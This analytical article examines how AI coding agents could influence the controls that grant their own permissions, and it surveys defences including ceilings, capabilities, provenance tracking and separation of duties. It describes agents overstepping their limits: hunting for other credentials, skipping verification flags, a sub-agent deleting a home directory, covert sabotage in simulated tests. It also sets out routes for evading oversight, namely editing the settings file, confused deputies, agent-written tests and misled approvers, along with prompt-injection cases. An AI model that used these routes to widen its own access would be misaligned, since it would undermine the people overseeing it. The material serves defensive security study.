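# When an AI agent can influence the process that sets its own permissions

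## What does it mean for an agent to influence its own permissions?

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act through tools, such as a command shell, a browser or an email account. Each action is a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments. Tool calls can delete files and send money, so the companies that build agents limit them. Some of those limits change while the agent works, and the agent's actions can affect how they change.

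Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test and finds that a software package is missing. The package has to come from the internet, but the agent has no network access, so something must decide whether to grant it.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts out in roughly this position. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do. By default, its commands can write only inside the active workspace and cannot reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask, for instance before it runs a command that needs the network. OpenAI uses finer network rules internally. According to its *Running Codex safely*, a managed network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

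The permission policy is the set of rules that allow a tool call, block it or send it for approval. The policy controller is the component, person or model that writes or changes those rules, or decides a request under them. In the example, the controller could be the developer, who reads the request and clicks "approve". Increasingly, it is another model. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent proposes an action, a separate permission checker judges whether the user's request and the context authorize it, and the agent receives a notice if the call is blocked. Anthropic's version for its coding agent, Claude Code, is called auto mode. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic was making it the default for new sessions on most plans from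 August 14.

Enforcing a decision is separate from making it. If the controller refuses the download, something still has to block it, and in both products the operating system does much of the blocking. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits that the user controls. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes an operating-system boundary around shell commands, which normally still go through their own permission flow.

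So even a small request involves several parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the actor choosing an action, the user who wanted the task done, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. A valid credential therefore doesn't establish that the user authorized this particular action.

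### Why permissions move during a task

Fixing an agent's permissions before work starts is simpler than changing them along the way, but the fixed permissions can turn out too broad or too narrow. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, show this with a coding agent that has permission to diagnose a test failure. A broad grant lets the agent finish the job, but the agent still has authority over the repository, the network and the credentials when the work moves on to a release that the user never considered. A narrow grant limits that authority, but eventually prevents the agent from finishing or brings back a prompt at every step. The permissions needed can change even when the agent doesn't, since pushing code to a shared server has consequences that editing it locally does not.

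A designer also can't always list the right permissions in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs permission to read more mail and post to Slack. A policy broad enough to allow every such task would be too permissive to stop attacks on any of them.

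Permissions may also need to shrink. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a trading agent whose evaluation assumed a certain level of market volatility. If a severe disruption breaks that assumption, a sensible system would cut the agent's position limits or require human approval for its trades, even though the model, tools and credentials haven't changed. Shajari notes that the general idea predates agents, since earlier work on usage control already included authorization decisions that continue throughout an access.

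The alternative is to ask a person to approve each action, but this wears people down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Some stop reading the prompts, and some write a rule to avoid them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do.

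Adaptive permissions, which change during use according to the task, the context or past behaviour, are therefore appealing. A change that allows at least one new action is an expansion, even if it also removes ten others. Any other change is a narrowing, and the two carry very different risks. In the email example, adding the right to post on Slack is an expansion, and restricting those posts to the user's own account is a narrowing. Shi and colleagues' system applies narrowings automatically and requires explicit approval for expansions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%.

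Expansion requests are awkward to handle because legitimate and hostile ones can arrive the same way. In the email example, the legitimate need to post on Slack arrived inside an email. A hostile instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger can arrive through the same tool during the same task. A controller that follows the task has to take in new information along the way, and much of it comes through the agent.

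### Four routes of influence

An agent influences its own permissions when its actions or outputs change which of its later tool calls go through. Some influence is harmless and even necessary. A coding agent that plainly requests network access, and gets it from a developer who understands the request, has influenced its permissions in the way everyone intended. Influence becomes a problem when the agent's contribution replaces a decision that belonged to someone else, which can happen in four ways.

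An agent can influence its own permissions most directly by editing the stored rules. For example, a coding agent with write access to its own settings file could add a line permitting network access, and its next download would go through without an approval prompt. To prevent this, OpenAI keeps Codex's configuration folder read-only even when it sits inside a workspace the agent can otherwise edit, and Anthropic's default block rules for auto mode cover an agent modifying its own permission configuration.

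An agent can also get a more powerful component to act for it without changing its own rules. The coding agent cannot reach the network, but it can change a build script that a server with full network access will later run. The server is then a confused deputy, a program led to use its authority for a party that lacks it. Ambient authority makes deputies easy to confuse because it applies to any resource a program names, even if the request itself carries no right to that resource.

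An agent may also be able to influence the signals, which are any information the controller uses to decide, such as a user's message, a test result or a device's location. If the controller widens access once the local tests pass, an agent that wrote those tests can influence the decision. Zhang and Zhang observe that test results, error rates and execution histories often come from the same session that stands to gain from them, which gives that session "partial control over its own privilege".

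Last, an agent can shape what a human approver sees. For example, it might describe a command as installing one test dependency, and the developer approves it without noticing that it also allows network access to every host. A model acting as the approver can be misled in the same way, so Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the input to auto mode's classifier, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls.

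These routes leave different traces. If the agent edits the settings file, an auditor who compares the file with last week's copy will find the extra line. With the other routes, the auditor will find either no change or one that the proper controller made for reasons that looked sound at the time.

Designers often address the signal problem by defining a trusted context, the information they assume an attacker cannot control. It usually includes the user's typed instructions and excludes web pages. But "attacker" normally means an outsider, so it's unclear where a test result belongs if the agent may have produced it without any outsider's involvement. When the concern is that an agent could influence its own permissions, designers need to be as suspicious of the agent's output as they are of a stranger's web page.

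### Influence without bad intent

An agent can do all of this without scheming. In Trębacz and colleagues' explanation, developers optimize the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. For an agent trying to fix a test, a missing permission is much the same kind of problem as a missing package, and capable agents are good at solving such problems.

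Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and all of them apply to the agent with the missing package.

The first item on Anthropic's list is overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped verification. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) classes this as a failure of authorization rather than capability, because the agent can finish the task and still do damage along the way.

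*SNARE* (2026) tested combinations of four coding agents and five models on harmless requests and recorded overeager behaviour in 19.51% of the tasks. The benchmark designs its scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the figure does not estimate the rate in daily use. A result more relevant to permissions appears in a review of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). It describes an experiment in which removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. The review interprets this as the agent responding to the stated scope rather than working out the boundary from the task itself. If so, a user who leaves out that statement loosens the agent's behaviour even though its permissions stay the same.

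An agent may also give a controller false information in good faith because it misjudges what an action will affect. For instance, it may mistake a shared resource for one that exists only for testing.

In prompt injection, an agent reads text in a file, page or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction, as with the hostile email in the inbox example. The motive comes from an outside attacker, who doesn't need the user's password because the agent already has the user's access.

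The remaining reason is that the model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, at the time of its Sonnet 4.6 model, that it did not see this in practice. In simulated tests that Anthropic described in the summer of 2026, one model covertly sabotaged its work, and several others took unauthorized steps but disclosed them.

Anthropic holds that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. A controller can therefore judge the download without diagnosing the agent's motive. This approach helps less with the signals the controller relies on, because an overeager agent may distort a test result by accident, whereas an agent under an attacker's instructions may distort whichever result the controller uses.

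### What a perfect enforcer leaves open

The standard account of what good enforcement requires in computer security comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Anderson wanted to guard against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run programs. He proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user running the program is allowed to do.

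Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that a program can alter guarantees nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely, or nobody can know that it works.

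He then applied the test to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke it. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

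The same questions apply to agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while the agent's file tools, its connections to outside tool servers and its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it. The sandbox alone therefore cannot be the reference monitor for the whole agent, so other checks have to cover the rest.

Suppose, though, that a monitor meets all three requirements. The coding agent cannot alter it or get around it, and every line of its code has been analyzed. The agent reports that the test needs a download from an unfamiliar site. The controller accepts the report and adds the site to the policy, and the monitor checks the download against the policy and allows it. If the report was wrong, the monitor has enforced a bad rule even though it worked exactly as it should.

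Anderson wrote that a program's references must stay within those authorized "by an external authority", and the monitor does not supply that authority. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes the checking mechanism as a device for containing programs and treats authorization as a separate mechanism. Anderson also expected authorizations to change often, so he thought the programs that maintain them would probably belong inside the protected core. An adaptive controller does the job of those maintenance programs, but it takes some of its information from the program it restrains.

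One partial remedy is a ceiling, the most an agent may ever do under a grant, fixed by someone other than the agent. Zhang and Zhang write the ceiling as a set of effects $B$. Whatever permissions $P_t^{\mathrm{prop}}$ the system proposes at time $t$, the monitor activates only the part that lies inside it:

$$P_t = P_t^{\mathrm{prop}} \cap B$$

If the developer's ceiling for the failing test allows access to only one package registry, nothing the agent reports can give it access to the rest of the internet. The protection is weaker below the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang argue that if the agent can produce the evidence that unlocks a permission, the security guarantee is still only $B$, however strict the evidence rule looks. For a tighter guarantee, the rule has to depend on at least one thing the session cannot produce under its current authority, such as an independently controlled evaluator's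 verdict or a fresh signature from a person.

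## How can a program misuse its authority for someone who lacks it?

A ceiling on an agent's permissions limits what the agent can do itself, but not what it can get a confused deputy, such as the build server, to do for it. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

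Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its engineers had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

The billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

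It's hard to say which component was at fault. Hardy considers having the compiler reject suspicious file names, but finds no version that works. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories. The compiler couldn't refuse every name in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. Checking only for the billing file would protect just that file, and the engineers would have to update the compiler whenever they added another sensitive one. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written and became unsafe only when the engineers granted the licence.

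Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It had the rights of the user who started it, which it needed for the debugging file, and the licence, which it needed for the statistics. It could not specify which source a request relied on. Because the authority was ambient, the compiler only had to name a file, and the operating system accepted the request if either source allowed it.

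Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the user's authority, and the request would fail if the user had named the billing file. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the fix did not easily extend to programs' powers over things other than files. The general rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

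### What counts as a confused deputy

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines the problem formally. Let $U$ be the user, $D$ the deputy and $(o, r)$ a privilege, meaning the right to perform operation $o$ on resource $r$. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

1. $U$ does not have the privilege $(o, r)$.
2. $D$ does have it.
3. $U$ sends $D$ a request.
4. As a consequence of that request, $D$ performs $o$ on $r$.

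Taken literally, this definition covers too much. Tymshare's users had no right to write to the statistics file, but the compiler did, and it wrote there when they ran it, as Tymshare intended.

Gallo therefore refines the definition in two ways. The request must specify the target, so writing to the statistics file doesn't count, because the compiler chose that file. The user must also lack the right to *cause* the action, which is different from the right to perform it directly. A customer who pays through a payment gateway has no access to the banking system behind it but is entitled to cause the payment, so the gateway isn't misusing its authority.

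An agent that asks for network access is asking a controller to do something the agent can't do itself. Whether this is misuse depends on what someone has authorized the agent to cause.

### Requests that carry their own authority

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. In a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would have passed the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user with no right to write the billing file could not have passed a capability for it. The compiler would never have handled file names, so the operating system would not have had to work out whose authority to apply.

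Programmers can get part of this effect on an ordinary operating system. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, describes a small launcher program with limited authority that opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler receives a number that represents the open file, and a process can't gain access to other files by guessing numbers.

Hardy's capability systems were usually smaller than the equivalents they replaced, though he had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage. The savings came from the many special-purpose mechanisms that capabilities made unnecessary. However, he reported that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. This complicates the use of capabilities for agents, which mostly run on operating systems built around ambient authority.

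Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved in a small model programming language that capabilities can't prevent every such attack. Capabilities work when the attacker has to give the deputy a reference to the target, but they can fail when the attacker only influences which of the deputy's own references get used. For example, a user might supply a number that the compiler uses to choose among its own files. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs that would rule out these attacks too, but these restrictions make the language useless for "almost all practical purposes". As an alternative, they examine provenance tracking, which records where each value came from and can guarantee safety with fewer restrictions.

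Language-model agents are especially exposed to this kind of indirect influence. If an agent already has the right to make payments, a hostile email can cause one by influencing whether the agent uses that right. Capabilities still help, mainly by making it easier to withhold that right in the first place, but each capability granted has to be narrow. Surapani and colleagues note that a capability for a whole email interface still authorizes too much, and they found no framework among the 89 sources they reviewed that enforces the capability approach all the way from the user to the tool.

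### Limiting the deputy to rights everyone holds

Another remedy lets the deputy keep its own rights, but while serving a request it may use only those that every party in the chain holds.

In Gallo's version, a request starts with a set of rights $C_0$, and each program that passes it on may keep or reduce the set but never add to it:

$$C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i$$

If $C_0$ doesn't include the right to write the billing file, the subset relations prevent any later program from acquiring that right while serving the request.

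Gallo also proves that a system is vulnerable to confused deputies if it judges actions only by the rights a program holds and lets programs hold rights of their own alongside those that come with a request. If a request arrives without the right to pay, but the program has that right from another source, a check of only the program's rights will allow the payment. Since real services need rights of their own, Gallo concludes that the check must also consider which request led to the action. This applies to capabilities too, because a capability stored during one task and used in another no longer shows on whose behalf the program is acting.

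One objection is that limiting Tymshare's compiler to shared rights would have stopped it from writing its statistics file, since its users could not write to that file. Gallo answers that writing statistics is the compiler's own action, with a separate origin, so the limit doesn't apply. But then something has to decide which actions are the program's own. Gallo acknowledges that a manipulated program could present an action caused by a request as one it had started itself, and leaves the problem to the system that enforces the model. The model also covers only linear chains, while teams of agents often split work and merge the results.

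### From a summary to a payment

Surapani and colleagues describe how the problem could arise in a team of agents. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

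The email's sender is $U$ in Gallo's definition and has no right to make payments from the account. Unlike Tymshare's user, the sender never logs in or addresses the deputy openly, and the request arrives in data that the agent was supposed to read. The compiler would also have done the same thing every time someone gave it that file name, whereas an agent might ignore one message and obey another worded slightly differently. Tymshare's operating system had information about both of the compiler's sources of authority, but in the invoice case the relevant facts are split between the first agent, which has the information that the task was read-only, and the payment service, which has only the credential.

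The payment might look exactly like a legitimate one. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same action can be proper or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. Checking this would require identifying which of the agent's inputs contained the instruction it followed. They treat this as an ideal that defences can only approximate, because the information has to come from inside a neural network.

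### Tracking who influenced an action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, avoid having to identify the instruction. Their system counts everyone whose information reached the agent, whether or not the agent obeyed it. An action escalates privilege if any party that influenced it lacks permission for it. Conflux therefore allows an action $a$ at time $t$ only if

$$P_t(u, a) \text{ holds for every } u \in DC(a),$$

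where $P_t(u, a)$ means that party $u$ may perform $a$, and $DC(a)$ is the recorded set of parties whose information reached the agent or the important arguments of the action. The permissions come from the organization's existing access-control system. In the invoice case, the email's sender would be in the set and has no right to make payments, so Conflux would block the payment without having to recognize the text as an attack.

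Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue for keeping this check outside the language model. An agent could read exactly the same words in two runs, written in one by someone with permission for the action and in the other by an attacker. A fixed rule that looks only at the text must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong in one of them. Telling the runs apart requires knowing who wrote the words, which the surrounding system can record.

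The proof that the rule prevents privilege escalation depends on five assumptions. Every action must go through the check, and the system must apply the rule correctly. The action carried out must be the one that the system checked, under permissions that are still current. The set of influencing parties must be known and not empty. The most demanding assumption is that the system records every influence accurately. If someone copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only the copier as its author, the set omits the attacker. The proof also fails if an attacker controls a relay that passes on one honest message and suppresses another, because the relay has shaped the agent's decision without appearing as an author.

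The rule is strict because each new source can only reduce what the agent may do. If the user had asked the agent to pay the supplier's invoice, Conflux would have blocked that payment too, because the supplier would have provided the amount. Sometimes the agent can avoid a block by reordering its work. If it needs one person's document for one action and another person's for a second, it can finish the first action before opening the second document. This doesn't help when a single action depends on both. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have specified a way for one party to delegate a right to another but have not enabled it in the running system.

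The main test of how much legitimate work the rule blocks used 351 artificial cases and no language model. When the system checked only the person making the request, it denied none of the 208 tasks that could be done safely, but left all 48 vulnerable cases open to misuse. Counting everyone who might have written the data protected all 48 but denied 35 of the 208 safe tasks. With authenticated records of the actual contributors, the system protected all 48 and denied no safe tasks. So the amount of legitimate work the rule blocks depends heavily on the quality of the records. The trials on AgentDojo covered only reading, so they didn't test whether Conflux would stop a harmful action.

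Another approach is to label the components in advance. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework that uses mandatory access control, in which a system-wide policy governs every component. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much damage it could do and how far to trust its output. Agents and databases also have trust labels. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of which components have passed information to which, and it searches the graph for forbidden paths before each tool call. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many other agents lie between them.

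Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a household that installs a web-search agent from an unverified source. The search agent can't operate the front door, but its hidden instructions make it ask the smart-lock agent to unlock it. Without protection, the smart-lock agent complies. SEAgent detects the path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocks the call.

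On AgentDojo, SEAgent cut the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero. In a separate test on harmless tasks, it raised no false alarms on tasks that needed one or two tools, but did so on two (5.13%) of those that needed three or more. Both began with a lookup on Wikipedia, which carried an "unfiltered" label, and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also reopen a route for hostile text, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

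There is much less evidence on confused deputies. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for these attacks and relied on the smart-lock case. They measured the performance of agent teams without the labels and policy enforcement, so they have no false-alarm rate for when one agent asks another for help.

### Losing the user's limits without an attacker

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent running with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorized. This incident doesn't fit the assumption in SEAgent's design that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to.

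Conflux might not help here either. If the user has the right to delete the files and nobody else has influenced the agent, every party in the set has permission. The rule checks whether the parties are allowed to perform the action, not whether the user wanted it this time.

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether agents still respect a user's limits when they delegate work. It contains 600 office tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, none of which involves an attacker. In each task, the user requests some work and reserves other actions for their own approval. For instance, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also has access to the tool that faxes it. Some runs used a single agent, and others used a network of peers. The rest used one or more layers of supervisors, which divided up the task and passed the parts down to workers that held the tools. The study covers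 90,000 runs, including those with defences.

These are the averages for five models without any defence:

| Team | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Four peers | 0.8% | 86.3% |
| One supervisor layer | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two supervisor layers | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three supervisor layers | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Adding a third layer of supervisors barely raised the completion rate but raised the rate of unauthorized actions by 8.1 points. The number of agents doesn't explain this increase, because the rate stayed below 1% in a network of eight peers. Xu and colleagues attribute it to supervisors restating the user's request. A worker in a hierarchy sees only what a supervisor passed on, so it can miss limits that a peer who receives the original request can see. More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff. Deeper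 teams didn't lose limits more often, but they had more opportunities to take actions that those limits would have ruled out. Deeper teams also made more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

The choice of worker model mattered. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in a hierarchy, the team took unauthorized actions in only 1.0% of tasks, even though Sol often failed to pass on the user's limits when delegating. When Sol led workers running the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. A company that tested only Sol in every role would think the system was safe, because Sol's restraint as a worker hides its failure to pass on limits as a supervisor.

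Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. In both, a separate agent writes a policy from the user's original request, and a monitor checks tool calls against a policy. One defence keeps the original policy outside the team and uses it for every call. This defence reduced unauthorized actions for every set of models, though not to zero, and blocked at most 3.5% of the calls the tasks required. The experiment automatically approved every confirmation request, so a real user might have stopped some of the remaining violations.

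In the other defence, each agent passes the policy down the chain and may narrow it but never widen it, much as in Gallo's model. This let no unauthorized action through, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls and cut completion by as much as 36.3 points, because supervisors couldn't foresee what their workers would need and removed too much. This is a serious practical objection to narrowing authority along a chain, though mainly when language models choose what to remove. If every agent had passed on the policy unchanged, the monitor would have applied the same policy as in the first defence.

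### When the deputy controls the policy

At the end of May 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over several Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. The assistant could add an email address to an existing account during a password reset, and the attackers got it to add their own addresses to other people's accounts. They never needed access to the victims' email, according to Paganini's *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* (2026). Meta says it has fixed the flaw (IBTimes UK, *The Chatbot Asked No Questions*, 2026).

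The assistant was a classic confused deputy. It had the right to change the accounts, and the attackers, who did not, got it to make changes for them by asking. Unusually, the change it made also affected later decisions about who controlled an account, because the email address on an account helps determine who can reset its password. Once the assistant had changed the address, the attackers could complete a reset and lock the owner out.

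A policy controller can fail in the same way. Here $U$ is the agent, $D$ is the controller, and the privilege is the right to change the agent's permission policy. The agent lacks that right, but its requests and reports can cause the controller to use it. A rule that forbids the agent from editing its own permissions doesn't prevent this, because the controller makes the edit.

The damage can also last longer than it did at Tymshare, where the compiler misused its authority over one file once. A bad rule in the network policy authorizes every later download it covers. Conflux would not catch the mistake, because it tests each action against the permissions in force at that moment, and its proof assumes that the attacker can't alter the access-control system.

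SEAgent allows something similar on a small scale. When one of its rules requires a person's decision, the user can choose to always allow the path that triggered the rule. SEAgent then writes a permanent exception for that path and gives it priority over its other rules. Because the agents' behaviour produced the path, a single mistaken approval can permanently authorize an agent's overreach.

If Conflux's rule also covered policy changes, it would block the developer's reasonable decision to allow a download along with the attacker's attempt to get one. The rule would require every party that influenced a change to have the right to make it. When an agent needs wider permissions, the agent itself usually reports the need, and it has no right to change the policy.

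Gallo's distinction between performing an action and causing it suggests a better limit. Someone other than the agent can decide in advance which policy changes the agent may cause. In the failing-test example, the developer could enforce the one-registry ceiling by giving the controller a capability to open access to that registry, but no general right to edit the network rules.

Within those bounds, the controller still has to determine whether the agent or the controller itself caused a change. The controller may widen the policy after reading the agent's error reports, without receiving an explicit request. The log would then record the change as the controller's own decision, a mislabelling that Gallo's model does not solve.

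## How do conventional systems stop users from granting themselves rights?

Deciding in advance which policy changes an agent may cause only helps if someone can work out what those changes could lead to. One harmless change can make another possible, and a long series of them might leave the agent with a right that nobody meant to give it. Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s, when they worried that users of a shared machine would pass rights to each other.

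### Why no general check can exist

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a protection system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. In their example, a program called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets a program called Joe execute Code and read Data:

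| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The table of rights changes only through a fixed list of commands. Each command can check for certain rights before making a few basic changes, such as adding a right or creating a file. In this system, any program can create a file and own it. Owners can grant and withdraw the rights to read, write and execute their files, but they can't give away ownership.

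Sam could grant Joe the right to write to Data, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects like Sam from the table before asking whether Joe could ever get that right. With Sam removed, nobody owns Data, and every command that grants a right to an existing file requires ownership, so Joe can never get the right to write to Data. If some series of commands could put a right in a cell that didn't have it before, the system "leaks" that right, and Harrison and colleagues call the system unsafe for that right.

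The answer is easy to find here because the commands are simple, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer the question correctly for every list of commands and every starting table. Their proof shows that such a table can act as a computer.

The computer in question is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, according to fixed rules. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape as a subject. Rights in the model are only labels, so a subject can store a symbol as a right over itself. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that represents the machine's internal state, and each subject owns the next one along. Here is a tape with two cells, which contain the symbols W and X. The machine is at cell 2 in state q, and "end" marks the last cell in use:

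| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | W | own |
| Cell 2 | | X, q, end |

Suppose a rule makes the machine replace X with Y, move left and change from state q to state p. The matching command checks that cell 1 owns cell 2 and that cell 2 has the rights X and q over itself. It then deletes X and q, gives cell 2 the right Y over itself, and gives cell 1 the right p over itself. If the machine runs out of tape, another command creates a new subject.

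The machine's final state is also a right, so the table leaks that right exactly when the machine reaches that state. No procedure can decide for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so no procedure can decide safety for every protection system. Harrison and colleagues add that there is even a single list of commands for which no procedure can decide safety for every starting table.

It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, as with Sam and Joe. Harrison and colleagues also found a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change, but they considered these unrealistic. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. Real computers can hold only a limited number of files, so the question is decidable in principle, but in the worst case the time needed probably still grows exponentially with the size of the table.

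Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper. They corrected the first, which was in a proof about how hard it is to check the systems with single-change commands. The second was in Harrison and colleagues' argument that questions about a particular file, such as whether Joe can get a right to Data, are equivalent to the general question. Tripunitara and Li proved by another method that the question about a particular file is undecidable too.

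An adaptive permission system can be described in the same way, with commands that run when the controller accepts a signal from the agent. If the controller can write arbitrary new rules and create new roles, no general tool can certify which rights the agent might end up with. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem for rights beyond it, because if no single command can add a right beyond the ceiling or change the ceiling, no series of commands can either.

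### A model simple enough to check

Researchers responded to this result by fixing the commands in advance. In the take-grant model, an arrow from one subject to another shows which rights the first has over the second. A subject with the *take* right over another can copy any right the other holds. A subject with the *grant* right over another can give the other any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects, and remove rights they hold.

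Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, found a fast test for whether a right can spread in this model. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, restates the result. If every item in the graph is an active subject, one subject can get a right exactly when another already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

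Surprisingly, the direction of the arrows doesn't matter. Suppose a coding agent has the grant right over a build server, and the server can write to a production database. The agent can apparently only give rights to the server, but the right to write to the database can still travel the other way:

1. The agent creates a shared folder and has both take and grant rights over it.
2. The agent gives the server the grant right over the folder.
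3. The server grants the folder the right to write to the database.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

Someone reviewing only the original arrow would probably miss this. The model can be checked because its four rules can't test arbitrary combinations of rights, so nobody can use them to build a computer. Creating new items doesn't complicate the test either, because a new item starts out connected only to its creator and so can't join two parts of the graph that weren't already connected.

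The server has to cooperate in step 3, and the test assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder therefore also studied theft, in which nobody who originally holds the right grants it. An active subject can steal a right when it can get the take right over someone who holds that right. The holder may still help in other ways, and Snyder notes that it "could be duped into participating", much like a confused deputy. He also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread. A designer could use this number to distinguish rights that an agent could get alone from rights that it could get only if several components failed together.

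The test is reliable only if the graph is accurate, though. A controller that widens access after a test passes doesn't fit any of the four rules, unless the designer represents it as a subject that might grant the right at any time. That assumption is pessimistic but appropriate if the agent may have written the test that the controller relies on.

### Keeping certification separate from use

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) addresses fraud and error in business records, where the main danger often comes from employees with legitimate access. In its model, users can change important data only through approved procedures. The system lists which users may run each procedure and on which data. Someone must also certify, or check, that each procedure does what it should.

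Under Clark and Wilson's rule, only a person allowed to certify a procedure may change the list of who can use it, and that person may not run the procedure. Otherwise, an accountant could certify a payment procedure that skips the check for delivered goods, add their own name to the list and use the procedure to pay a company that doesn't exist. When different people certify and run the procedure, the fraud requires collusion or a certifier who fails to notice the missing check.

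Clark and Wilson apply the same idea to the work itself. One person might order goods, another record their arrival and a third authorize payment, so the records are likely to match what happened. The certification rule protects this arrangement, because an employee who could rewrite the lists could assign all three jobs to themselves.

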